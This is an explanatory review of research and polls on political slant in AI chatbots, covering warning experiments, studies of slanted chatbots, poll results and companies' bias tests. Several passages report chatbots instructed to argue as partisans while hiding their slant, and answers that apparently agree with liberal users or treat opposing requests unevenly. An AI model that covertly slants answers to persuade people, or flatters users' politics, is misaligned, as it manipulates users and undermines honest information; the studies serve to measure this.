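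Complete changes of mind also became less common. In the control group, 34.4% of participants switched to the economists' view or no longer agreed at all with their original belief, compared with 22.1% in the group with the strong warning. ChatGPT still had most of its usual effect on people who had just read that it was biased against them.

To check that the warnings had changed perceptions, the researchers asked participants after the conversation whether ChatGPT had a left-wing or right-wing bias. Both the light and the strong warning increased the share of Democrats and Republicans who saw a bias against their own party. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see such a bias, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after either warning. People who used the same model with the same instructions therefore saw its slant in opposite directions,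 depending on which facts they had read.

Some participants may have repeated what they had read in the survey, since between 76% and 80% could later say correctly which bias, if any, they had read about. That would inflate the change in perceived slant. It explains the loss of persuasion less convincingly, because the researchers measured persuasion with a question about economics, which they asked before the question about ChatGPT's bias.

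### Why the warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive

Only the warnings that named a political direction had a noticeable effect. The undirected warning, which advised people to treat AI systems as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth", had almost none, so general caution does not seem to explain the result. No participants read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the experiment cannot show whether people resist any partisan source or only one biased against their party.

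The transcripts give some idea of how people resisted. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more, with little evidence that they were more dismissive. If they had merely stopped paying attention to a source they distrusted, they would have written less. GPT-5 mini judged tone by comparing pairs of transcripts, with about 30 comparisons for each transcript, so the tone results, unlike the word counts, depend on an LLM judge.

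These arguments also make it harder to claim that the warning changed only perception. ChatGPT's instructions were the same in every condition, but its replies depended on what people wrote, so someone who objected for three rounds would have read different text from someone who asked polite questions. Some of the lost persuasion may have come from the changed conversation, and ruling that out would require an experiment with a fixed answer. The earlier experiments with an article on gun regulation used fixed text, and the byline still changed how biased the article seemed.

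The strong warning also led participants to rate ChatGPT as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, and made them less willing to have an AI challenge their views again, by 0.20. Their support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy fell by 0.24. General trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10, so the warning mostly lowered opinions of AI's role in political and economic discussion.

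The warnings had similar effects on strong and weak partisans, and on people with high and low trust in AI. The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, Republicans may have had less to learn from the warnings because many had already heard that AI was "woke".

Resistance had a clear downside in this experiment because it led people to keep beliefs that most economists consider mistaken. It would not have that downside on a value question, such as whether to keep the death penalty. But even in this experiment, the participants' suspicion was partly justified, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for one side.

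### Slanted chatbots without a warning

In the reverse design, researchers slant the chatbot without telling participants. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fisher also led the separate essay arguing that complete political neutrality is impossible.

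For the conservative version, the researchers added an instruction to every message telling the model to respond as a "radical right US Republican", to support or oppose the policy under discussion, and to avoid words such as "conservative" that would give the slant away. The liberal version had an equivalent instruction. The comparison chatbot was also instructed, in its case to answer as a neutral US citizen. The study therefore compares slanted answers with deliberately neutral ones and does not measure the effect of default answers.

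In one task, people learned about two obscure policies by chatting with the model, and rated their support for each before and after. One policy was usually popular with conservatives, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the other with liberals, such as zoning that allows apartment buildings. People mostly used the model like a search engine, and about 81% of opening messages were questions about what the policy was.

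The slanted chatbots moved people in both parties, including those whose party disagreed with the slant. On the conservative policies, the liberal chatbot reduced support among Republicans as well as Democrats, and the conservative chatbot increased it among Democrats. On the liberal policies, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties. In the study's statistical model for these policies, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift, compared with the neutral chatbot.

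The liberal chatbot had no extra effect on support for the liberal policies, apparently because the neutral one had already raised it among both Democrats and Republicans. One of these policies was the Lacey Act, a law against illegal trade in wildlife and plants, which a conservative might support because it punishes crime. Even a neutral chatbot can change opinions by telling people about something they had barely heard of.

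In the other task, participants acted as mayors and divided leftover money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. The table shows how far people moved, in percentage points of the budget, when the chatbot's slant opposed their party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
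| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Every change is in the direction of the chatbot's slant. But these changes are measured from people's own first proposals, and some might have occurred after talking to any chatbot. Compared with the neutral version, four of the eight changes were statistically significant at the 5% level: education and veterans for Democrats, and education and public safety for Republicans. The evidence that people moved towards the opposing side is therefore good overall but weak for some of the services.

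The researchers had GPT-4 label the conversations and found no significant difference in the slanted chatbots' persuasion techniques, but clear differences in what they emphasized. The conservative chatbot talked about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one talked about an equitable society and vulnerable residents. Each consideration is reasonable on its own, which may help explain why people could miss the slant.

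### How many people noticed, and whether it helped

After both tasks, the participants said whether they thought the models had been "biased in any way". Among those who had used a slanted chatbot, 54% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes".

The 54% figure probably overstates how many people recognised the political slant. The question did not mention politics, and about 15% of people who used the neutral chatbot also said it was biased (17 of 111, inferred from the published counts). Subtracting this from 54% suggests that the slant led only about 39% of people to report bias. The slanted chatbots had instructions to play a radical partisan, so a milder slant might be even harder to notice, although they also had instructions to hide their slant.

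Fisher and colleagues concluded that people who recognised a chatbot's bias were influenced as much as those who did not, but they acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The researchers also did not randomly assign who noticed the bias. People who noticed may have differed in other ways, and being swayed by a chatbot may have affected whether people called it biased.

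The analysis could also have missed a protective effect of noticing the slant. The researchers scored liberal shifts in opinion as negative and conservative shifts as positive, then added one term for whether people had judged the chatbot correctly. If noticing reduced the chatbot's influence, it would raise scores with the liberal chatbot and lower them with the conservative one. Suppose the liberal chatbot moved people by −1 and the conservative one by +1, and noticing halved both effects. People who noticed would score 0.5 higher with the liberal chatbot and 0.5 lower with the conservative one. With equal numbers in each group, a single term would average these differences to zero.

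The published results therefore do not settle whether noticing a chatbot's slant helps users resist it. The same problem affects the study's more hopeful finding about knowledge of AI. Democrats who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI than most people moved less towards the conservative policies, or further against them. They may have resisted the conservative chatbot, or they may have moved in a liberal direction whichever chatbot they used. Testing whether noticing or knowledge protects users would require estimating the effect separately for each slant.

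### Slant in accounts of historical events

Slant can have an effect even when the reader does not debate with the chatbot. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up departments of Ethnic Studies.

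People read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions written by GPT-4o, with a default, liberal or conservative framing. To create the liberal and conservative versions, the researchers gave the model political opinions taken from survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Readers then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored those views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

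| Summary | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |

The effects are small. If one reader in ten moved one step to the left and the rest didn't move, the difference would be 0.10. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he had half expected to find no effect. The team had deliberately chosen events that few people know much about, and he thinks a summary of the September 11 attacks would probably not have changed anyone's views. He also suggests that small effects could accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

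The result for the default summaries is the most relevant to ordinary use, because nobody had asked the model to take a side, but it is less certain than the result for the liberal summaries. The default summaries had a significant effect when all readers were analysed together, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further statistical analysis moderately favoured no effect within each group. The liberal summaries moved all three groups by about the same amount.

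The experiment also measures the default text's effect only relative to Wikipedia's. The default text left readers further to the left, but even neutral text could do that if Wikipedia's summaries lean slightly right. Shu and colleagues offer some other evidence that the difference comes from GPT-4o. It also tended to frame other events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests, even when they removed an instruction to write as a historian and teacher.

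The conservative framing had a clear effect only on readers who were already conservative. GPT-4o may have written less convincing text when the instruction conflicted with its usual framing. Liberals may also have resisted arguments they disagreed with, but the Democrats in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues moved towards the views of a conservative chatbot. Whether people reject slant from the other side may depend on the topic or on whether they can ask questions.

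The history experiment measured opinions, and the article gives no figure for how many readers noticed the framing. The experiment therefore shows that accurate text can change people's opinions through emphasis, but not whether those people would have called the text slanted.

### Slant that matches the reader's views

People may be less likely to object to a slant they share. *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Messer, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 513 participants. People accepted and relied on generative AI more when they thought its political bias matched their own views. They were also more willing to give it access to sensitive functions on their phones, and more likely to support its use for loan decisions and social media moderation.

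Participants also took the match as a sign that the AI was more objective. A person can therefore recognise that a chatbot shares their politics and still not consider it biased. This fits the approval ratings in PARETO, where people considered one-sided answers that supported their own position about as fair as balanced ones.

Fisher and colleagues' experiment with slanted chatbots could have directly tested whether people notice a slant less often when it matches their party, but they do not report that comparison. The overall rate of 54% could hide a large difference. For example, if the two groups were equal in size, and 74% of people noticed an opposing slant but only 34% noticed a matching one, the overall rate would still be 54%.

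Some of the published conversations show how a slant that matches the user's own politics might go unchallenged. One Republican using the conservative chatbot began to favour apartment zoning after hearing what it involved. The chatbot then raised objections about traffic, property values and the character of neighbourhoods. The participant praised its "great points" and ended up strongly opposed. Other participants argued with a chatbot from the opposing side or became visibly frustrated with it. These are selected examples, but if they are typical, people are most alert to slant when they already have a reason to resist it.

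### The missing test of model names

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that labels the same political answer with different chatbots' names, such as ChatGPT for some readers and Grok for others. Such a test would show how much a company's reputation adds to perceived slant. The closest evidence comes from news, where putting CNN's or Fox's name on an identical report sometimes changed how biased people thought it was.

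The strong warning about ChatGPT also used a company's reputation, since it included facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It reduced persuasion only slightly more than the warning about training data, and the difference could be due to chance. But people saw the facts about Altman together with the claim about the data, so the experiment cannot show what effect his name alone would have had. Elon Musk is also much more closely associated with one party than Altman is, so Grok's name might have a larger effect.

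Grok would be the most interesting case, because readers in the blind ratings placed it on the left despite its owner's politics. Researchers could test the effect of its name by telling half the readers which company's model wrote each answer, which would not require deceiving anyone.

### When perceived slant and influence come apart

The warning experiment shows that perceived slant can change even when the model and its instructions do not. A news story about a company's chief executive or training data could therefore worsen its ratings even if the chatbot's answers stayed the same. Conversely, a company with a good reputation could release a more slanted model without people noticing immediately.

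The evidence that text can influence people who do not see it as slanted is less direct. Nearly half the people who used a slanted chatbot reported no bias, but Fisher and colleagues do not publish separate shifts for them. If only the people who noticed the bias had shifted, their average shift would have been almost twice that of the whole group. It is more plausible that the others shifted too, since people can be persuaded without recognising bias. Perceived slant is therefore a poor measure of how much an answer influences its readers.

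An experiment that varied both the warning and the slant would show whether warnings help people judge the text or just make them suspicious. Some participants would use a slanted chatbot and others a neutral one, and half of each group would first read a warning. A useful warning would reduce the influence of the slanted chatbot much more than that of the neutral one. If the warning reduced both equally, people would be rejecting balanced information along with the slant.

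## Opinion polls on whether chatbots are politically biased

Most American voters tell pollsters they don't trust AI on politics, but their answers rarely show whether they object to political bias or something else. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 57% of voters trusted AI "not very much" (29%) or "not at all" (28%) to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people for the news service between 1 and 4 June 2026. The sample included 1,013 Democrats, 915 Republicans and 297 independents who leaned towards neither party.

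The Center Square reports that 39% of Republicans trusted AI "a great deal", compared with 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents. The five-point gap between the parties has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so chance could account for most of it. "A great deal" probably also overstates how much these voters trusted AI. The three groups average about 35%, which leaves only about 8% of voters for "don't know" and every answer between "a great deal" and "not very much". The article may have combined two answers, such as "a great deal" and "some".

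### How trust varies with the question

Other polls have found much less trust. *Where Americans get and trust political information* (Shin, 2026) reports on a nationally representative survey of 2,954 people that Washington University's Weidenbaum Center ran in October 2025. In it, 12% trusted political information from chatbots "most of the time" or "just about always", compared with 20% for social media and 37% for traditional media. More than half "almost never" trusted chatbots.

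A small change in the question can make a large difference to the result. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026. When asked how much they trusted various sources for information about the government, 71% trusted chatbots "only a little" or "not at all", the worst result for any source. But only 49% were "not very" or "not at all" confident that information from "artificial intelligence, chatbots or search results, is reliable and factual". Sampling can't explain this difference, because the same people answered both questions. The first question was about chatbots and the government, while the second also covered AI search results and didn't specify a subject.

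People may also distrust AI on politics because they distrust most political information. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports on a Change Research survey of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters, from 5 to 10 May 2026. The pollsters asked whether AI tools or the candidates gave more accurate information about candidates. Of the respondents, 36% chose the candidates, 14% chose AI, 14% considered them equally accurate, and 36% said neither was accurate. Among independents, 56% said neither. In the AP-NORC poll, 41% thought the results from AI chat programs were rarely or never based on facts, compared with 53% for the Republican Party's campaign messages and 47% for the Democratic Party's.

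### Inaccurate, untrustworthy or politically biased

The Center Square's question combines accuracy and bias, so voters could have answered "not very much" for different reasons. Some voters might think that chatbots get voting deadlines wrong, others that they favour the Democrats, and others that nobody should rely on a machine for political judgement.

An answer can be inaccurate without being politically slanted. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common voter questions and found that they failed to give complete and consistent answers. They directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time, which could make it harder to vote but favours neither party. The Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty looked left-leaning mainly because it left out the other side's arguments, an omission that can slant an answer even when everything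 in it is accurate.

People can distrust a chatbot on politics without thinking it is politically biased. ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*, on a 2024 poll, quotes Jim Duggan, a conservative who used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never ask it about the presidential election. "I just don't think AI produces truth," he said, explaining that grammar is concrete but political judgement isn't. He did not accuse AI of favouring the left.

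Respondents may not distinguish between these complaints. For the Center for Communication and Civic Renewal's *How Americans' Views Have Changed Under Trump* (2026), YouGov surveyed 2,000 people between 23 March and 14 April 2026 and asked them to rate AI on accuracy, usefulness, safety, ethics and several other qualities. The ratings were so similar that the researchers combined them into one index from 0 to 100, with an average of 49. People with a low opinion of AI may therefore give it low marks for whatever quality a pollster names. In the AP-NORC poll, 63% said it was extremely or very important that factual information provide more than one viewpoint, so some who doubt that AI is "factual" may mean that it is one-sided.

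Opinions about different qualities of AI can still change separately, so a single question about trust can miss some changes. The share of adults who lacked confidence that AI information was reliable and factual fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Yet AP-NORC also found that the share who expected AI to do society more harm than good rose from 44% in 2025 to 52% in 2026.

### Direction and "don't know"

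Unlike the blind ratings, these poll questions don't cover which way chatbots lean. The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026) quotes Westwood, one of the researchers behind those ratings, as saying that both Democrats and Republicans "don't trust AI to be neutral". The conservative outlet gives no figures to support this, and the claim doesn't specify which way either group thinks AI leans. It could describe both a Democrat who thinks Grok serves Elon Musk and a Republican who thinks ChatGPT serves liberals.

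The experiment with warnings about ChatGPT included a question about the direction of its political bias, but most people who saw no warning had no strong view, even though they had just talked with it. People who have never used ChatGPT presumably have even less basis for an opinion.

"Don't know" answers are likely to be common in any poll on whether chatbots are politically biased. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, 96% knew at least a little about AI, but about half never used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In the same survey, 16% were unsure whether AI would make their personal information less secure. Judging political slant requires more specific knowledge than that question does, and people who can't choose "don't know" may guess or pick a middle option.

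A gap between Republicans and Democrats can appear or disappear depending on whether pollsters count people who answer "don't know." In an invented example, 40 of 100 Republicans say chatbots lean left, 20 give another answer and 40 don't know. Of 100 Democrats, 20 say left, 10 give another answer and 70 don't know. The gap is 20 points if the pollster counts everyone, but it disappears if the pollster counts only people with an opinion, because two-thirds of that group in each party say left. Anyone who claims that "most people" see a left lean therefore needs to specify which people they counted.

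### Reputation and experience

A poll measures a chatbot's reputation, and people can form an opinion of a chatbot from sources such as news coverage, without reading any of its answers. Fox News reports criticism that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have a liberal slant, including studies by the right-leaning Media Research Center. Someone who reads this could tell a pollster that chatbots lean left without ever having used one. They might be right, but their answer would repeat the critics' claim without adding independent evidence for it.

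Respondents would rely even more on reputation if asked about named chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini, but one in ten or fewer used Grok or Claude. If a pollster asked all adults which way Grok leans, at least nine in ten would be judging a chatbot they don't use, and many might go by Musk's politics.

Polls also aren't tied to particular models. Someone who said in June 2026 that AI was biased might have been thinking of a current version of ChatGPT, an answer they read two years earlier, or the AI summary above their search results.

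### How many people ask chatbots about elections

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that 8% of 5,273 US adults surveyed between 12 and 18 October, a few weeks before the midterm elections, said they were using chatbots for election information. The figure was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people.

Other estimates are much higher. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives a range from Pew's 8% to 40%. The higher figure, from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, is the share of adults who have used AI for election-related information. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found, in a survey of 1,000 adults from 6 to 16 March, that 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves 44%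 who did. The table shows how the estimates vary with the activity pollsters asked about.

| Source | Fieldwork | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | July–August 2026 | Usually going to a chatbot first to check election news | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | October 2026 | Using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Using chatbots to get news | 13% |
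| Caucus AI | May 2026 | Being likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates (voters only) | 15% |
| Shin | October 2025 | Getting political information from a chatbot in the past week | about 20% |
| AP-NORC | July–August 2026 | Getting information about the government from a chatbot at least weekly | 22% |
| Verasight | March 2026 | Ever using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 44% |

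Much of the variation seems to depend on whether people looked for political information or came across it. Of the 682 people in Shin's survey who got political information from a chatbot in the past week, only 33% said they had used one to find information about politics. That is about 7% of all adults, close to Pew's figure. The match may be partly a coincidence, since 44% of the same group used a chatbot to check or understand current events, which often involve politics.

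Verasight's higher figure may also reflect the wording of its question, which began "When using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" and asked people for their reasons. This implied that they used chatbots this way, although "never" was an option. Another option, fact-checking something seen online, may have reminded people of uses they wouldn't otherwise have counted as political.

Willingness to use a chatbot is also a poor guide to actual use. About 37% of Verasight's respondents said they would be comfortable "using an AI chatbot to help you decide which candidate to vote for". In Pew's survey, 40% of those using chatbots for election information wanted suggestions about how to vote. These people were about 3% of all adults. Planned use has hardly grown, even though the share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern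 About the Use of AI* (2023) found that 14% of adults were at least somewhat likely to use AI for information about the 2024 presidential election, while 15% of voters expected to use chatbots in 2026. These two polls covered different populations and elections, so their results are not directly comparable.

Estimates that count only chatbot use leave out people who read AI-generated summaries in search results. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten adults read such summaries, and 62% of voters in Caucus AI's poll expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Some of those voters will read AI text about the election without thinking of it as using AI.

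### The party gap in polls and in blind ratings

Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in the blind ratings, but they don't appear more suspicious of AI in polls. In Shin's survey, about one in ten people in each party trusted chatbots for political information. By contrast, more than half of Democrats trusted traditional media, but only about a quarter of Republicans did.

Where polls find a gap between the parties, Democrats are usually more sceptical than Republicans. In Verasight's poll, 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. The average rating on the Center for Communication and Civic Renewal's index was 47 among Democrats and 51 among Republicans. These differences are small, and the one in Verasight's poll could easily be due to chance.

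The partisan gap is clearer for AI companies. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier the parties did not differ meaningfully. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's score in an annual poll on company reputations was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024. Yet in May 2025, readers had seen the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models. Republicans may like the company without agreeing with ChatGPT's answers, or Democrats may dislike it for reasons unrelated to those answers. Axios notes that the shift followed a change of president, so attitudes to the industry may partly reflect which party holds the White House.

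Subtracting one of these gaps from the gap in the blind ratings would make little sense, because the polls measure trust or confidence and the ratings measure the direction of perceived slant. The polls weaken one explanation for the blind ratings, that Republicans saw more slant because they disliked AI in general. Shin's survey, conducted soon after the late-summer ratings, found no sign of greater distrust among Republicans. A narrower suspicion could still have contributed, since people can welcome AI at work and still expect it to lean left on gun control. To detect that, pollsters would need to ask the same people separately how accurate they think a named chatbot is, which way it leans, and whether they have used it.

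## How perceived slant compares with other measures of slant

Researchers, journalists and AI companies often measure slant without asking ordinary readers. They give models political questionnaires, classify answers by hand, or have an LLM judge score them. Questionnaires and hand coding support readers' general impression that chatbots lean left, and the main hand-coded test also put Google's Gemini closest to neutral. The companies' own tests mostly measure whether a model treats both sides alike, rather than which way its answers lean. Results differ most between methods for Grok and DeepSeek.

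### Questionnaires that force a choice

Political questionnaires measure slant by the positions a model takes when it has to agree or disagree. The Political Compass, a popular online test with 62 items, places each respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave this test and two similar ones to 26 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Compass placed about 96% of the models in its left-libertarian quarter and none on the right.

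Each model took each test ten times, and its scores changed little between attempts. Differences between models accounted for about 90% or more of the variation. But consistent scores don't show that a test measures what it is meant to measure. The models' scores on the Compass's social axis had almost no correlation (0.05) with their scores on another test's scale of state authority, but a much stronger one (−0.64) with cultural progressivism. A "libertarian" score on the Compass may therefore reflect progressive answers on culture and no particular position on state power.

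The centre of a questionnaire is also somewhat arbitrary. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a Manhattan Institute report, Rozado warns that political tests inevitably have "their own calibration biases". Some researchers use a country's parties as the reference point instead. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave several popular models a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 general election (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). The models came out centrist or left of centre in Danish politics, which has a different centre from American politics.

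Forcing a choice can also make a small preference look like a large one. Suppose a model slightly favors the left-wing answer on each of 60 items. In free text, it could set out both sides and end with a mild preference. If it has to agree or disagree, it could choose the left-wing answer all 60 times, as a committed partisan would.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Wendy Tam uses this problem to reconcile the balanced text she got from Llama 3.1 8B with earlier findings that models lean left. Her explanation is plausible, but she gave the model only open-ended prompts and took the questionnaire results from other studies. The study therefore does not show that the same model leans left on a questionnaire and hedges in free text.

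Tam's results also show how a measure can put the zero point in the wrong place. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, she found a pattern inside the model that distinguished Republican from Democratic text. When the model completed her 84 prompts, almost all of its internal scores were slightly on the Republican side, even though the text was balanced. About two-thirds of the offset came from the average score of the tweets. Much of the rest came from a feature associated with formal, structured writing, which was more common in the Republican tweets. The model therefore scored as slightly Republican for reasons unrelated to policy views.

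Questionnaires can still reveal preferences that don't show in balanced text. A commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* imagines a model that always presents both sides' arguments but picks the left-wing policy whenever it has to choose. OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of everyday use, which is a good reason not to use them to measure slant in ordinary answers.

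Questionnaires are more useful for tracking changes in a model's slant, because a misplaced centre affects every version in the same way. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* uses the Political Compass to examine whether a new class of more conservative chatbots has become less liberal.

### The Washington Post's hand coding

For the Washington Post's June 2026 test, Schaul collected 30 answers from each of six models through the companies' developer interfaces, with personalisation off. He classified each answer by whether it contained phrases supporting left-leaning positions, right-leaning positions or both. With 30 answers per model, one answer changes a model's result by about three percentage points. Business Today gives the full results for four of the models, and the last two columns are derived from those results.

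| Model | Only left | Both sides | Only right | One-sided in total | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% | 83% | 77 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 43% | 43 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 73% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% | 7% | 7 points |

The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers. Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab markets as conservative, did so in 50%.

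Grok and Gemini had the same difference between their rates of left-only and right-only answers, but Gemini usually presented both sides, while Grok usually took one side and often switched sides. A user who asked Grok about a single issue would probably get a one-sided answer.

OpenAI and Google both said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The replication in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* obtained similar results with the Post's prompt, but much lower figures without parts of that prompt.

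| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left | Claude Opus 4.8, only left |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's prompt | about 80% | 38% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions removed | 16% | 0% |

The word limit had a large effect. The rest of the prompt also mattered, although none of it concerned politics. Further tests suggested that the cause was an instruction not to give "the essay" a title. The word "essay" may have encouraged the models to argue for one side, but the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

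The Post's prompt may also have affected the reader ratings of 2025, because Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used the same prompt with a longer answer length. If the older models reacted to it as GPT-5.5 did, readers saw more one-sided answers than they would have without it. The prompt may have exaggerated the differences between models as well. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude was about 42 points with the prompt and 25 without it, so giving every model the same instructions does not guarantee a fair comparison.

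The last row of the table needs more caution because it changes the questions as well as the prompt. It includes only the questions, about 19 of the 30, on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This filter reasonably excludes proposals such as military conquest, which few conservatives support, but it also means the result applies only to issues with substantial support on both sides.

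The wording of a question can cause a similar problem. One asked whether the government should decide which classes colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Many conservatives would also say they support academic freedom, so an answer that defends it is not clearly left-leaning.

The replication still found slant in GPT-5.5's answers. It removed the fringe questions and the system prompt, and used two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which graded the answers more strictly. About 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21% did not treat right-leaning arguments substantively. For Claude Opus 4.8, 30% of answers showed a preference for the left, and all of them treated right-leaning arguments substantively.

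The Post's test therefore seems to have overstated how often GPT-5.5 leaves out the other side, but its figure for left-leaning answers may be close to the share that favour the left in some way. Readers might react differently to these two kinds of slant, because an answer with no opposing argument is easy to recognise as one-sided, while one that explains both positions but favours one may seem fair.

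### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests during a political campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025, the White House demanded ideologically neutral AI, and Schaul reports that the executive order behind the demand says models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic presented its results as the administration intensified this campaign. The two companies defined ideological bias differently, and in *AI's Political Architecture*, written late that year, Hall complained that the government had not yet explained how to define or measure it.

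OpenAI treats bias as any departure from objectivity, whichever side benefits. Its test includes five questions on each topic, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, for example, a neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while a charged conservative one includes the claim that the country is "being invaded". OpenAI uses GPT-5 thinking to score the answers from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more bias. The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

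These scores do not show whether an answer leans left or right, so they cannot confirm or refute readers' view that ChatGPT leans left. But OpenAI reports that strongly charged liberal questions made answers less objective than strongly charged conservative ones did. Because the test counts amplifying the user's slant as bias, that difference may partly reflect a tendency to agree with liberal users.

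OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because few responses are about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, a rate of 0.01% would mean that one political response in ten was biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead defines slant as unequal treatment of opposing requests. The company gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair written from opposite political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers to each pair were similarly detailed, helpful and well supported.

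A model can do well on this test and still have slanted default answers. It might write an excellent essay for each side of the death penalty debate on request, yet argue for abolition when someone asks whether the country should keep executions.

Even-handedness in this sense also differs from balance within an answer. Llama 4 had by far the lowest even-handedness score, at 66%, but it was among the four models that most often acknowledged opposing views, at 31%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest even-handedness score, at 97%, was not among those four.

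Anthropic tested the models under somewhat different conditions. Claude had its usual system prompt, which includes instructions on political neutrality, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. This may have raised Claude's score, but Gemini and Grok 4 still scored slightly higher.

A later test also examines tone. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models praise and criticise each half of 50 political pairs, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. GPT-5.5 judged whether each model used similar rhetoric for both halves and gave useful answers. The commercial models scored between 25% and 47% for consistent rhetoric, and higher for helpfulness.

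In one of the study's examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a strong criticism of Christianity but refused to write "a blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead. A person who saw only one of these answers might find nothing wrong with it. Blind ratings of single answers could therefore miss slant that is obvious when the two answers appear together.

Phan and colleagues also found that prompting Claude with Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness made its rhetoric more consistent but reduced its helpfulness by about as much. They score the two qualities separately so that a model cannot do well just by hedging.

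### Whether LLM judges can stand in for readers

The main argument for LLM judges is that they can grade thousands of answers whenever a company changes a model, and apply the same instructions each time. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

Much of the 92% agreement could be due to chance, because most answers passed the test. The six models averaged about 90% for even-handedness, and two judges who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the pairs used to compare the judges were similar, GPT-5 and Claude agreed more often than chance would predict, but the human graders barely did.

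Models can agree and still be wrong, since they may share the same mistakes. Disagreement between people can also be informative, and a judge that always gives a single answer hides it.

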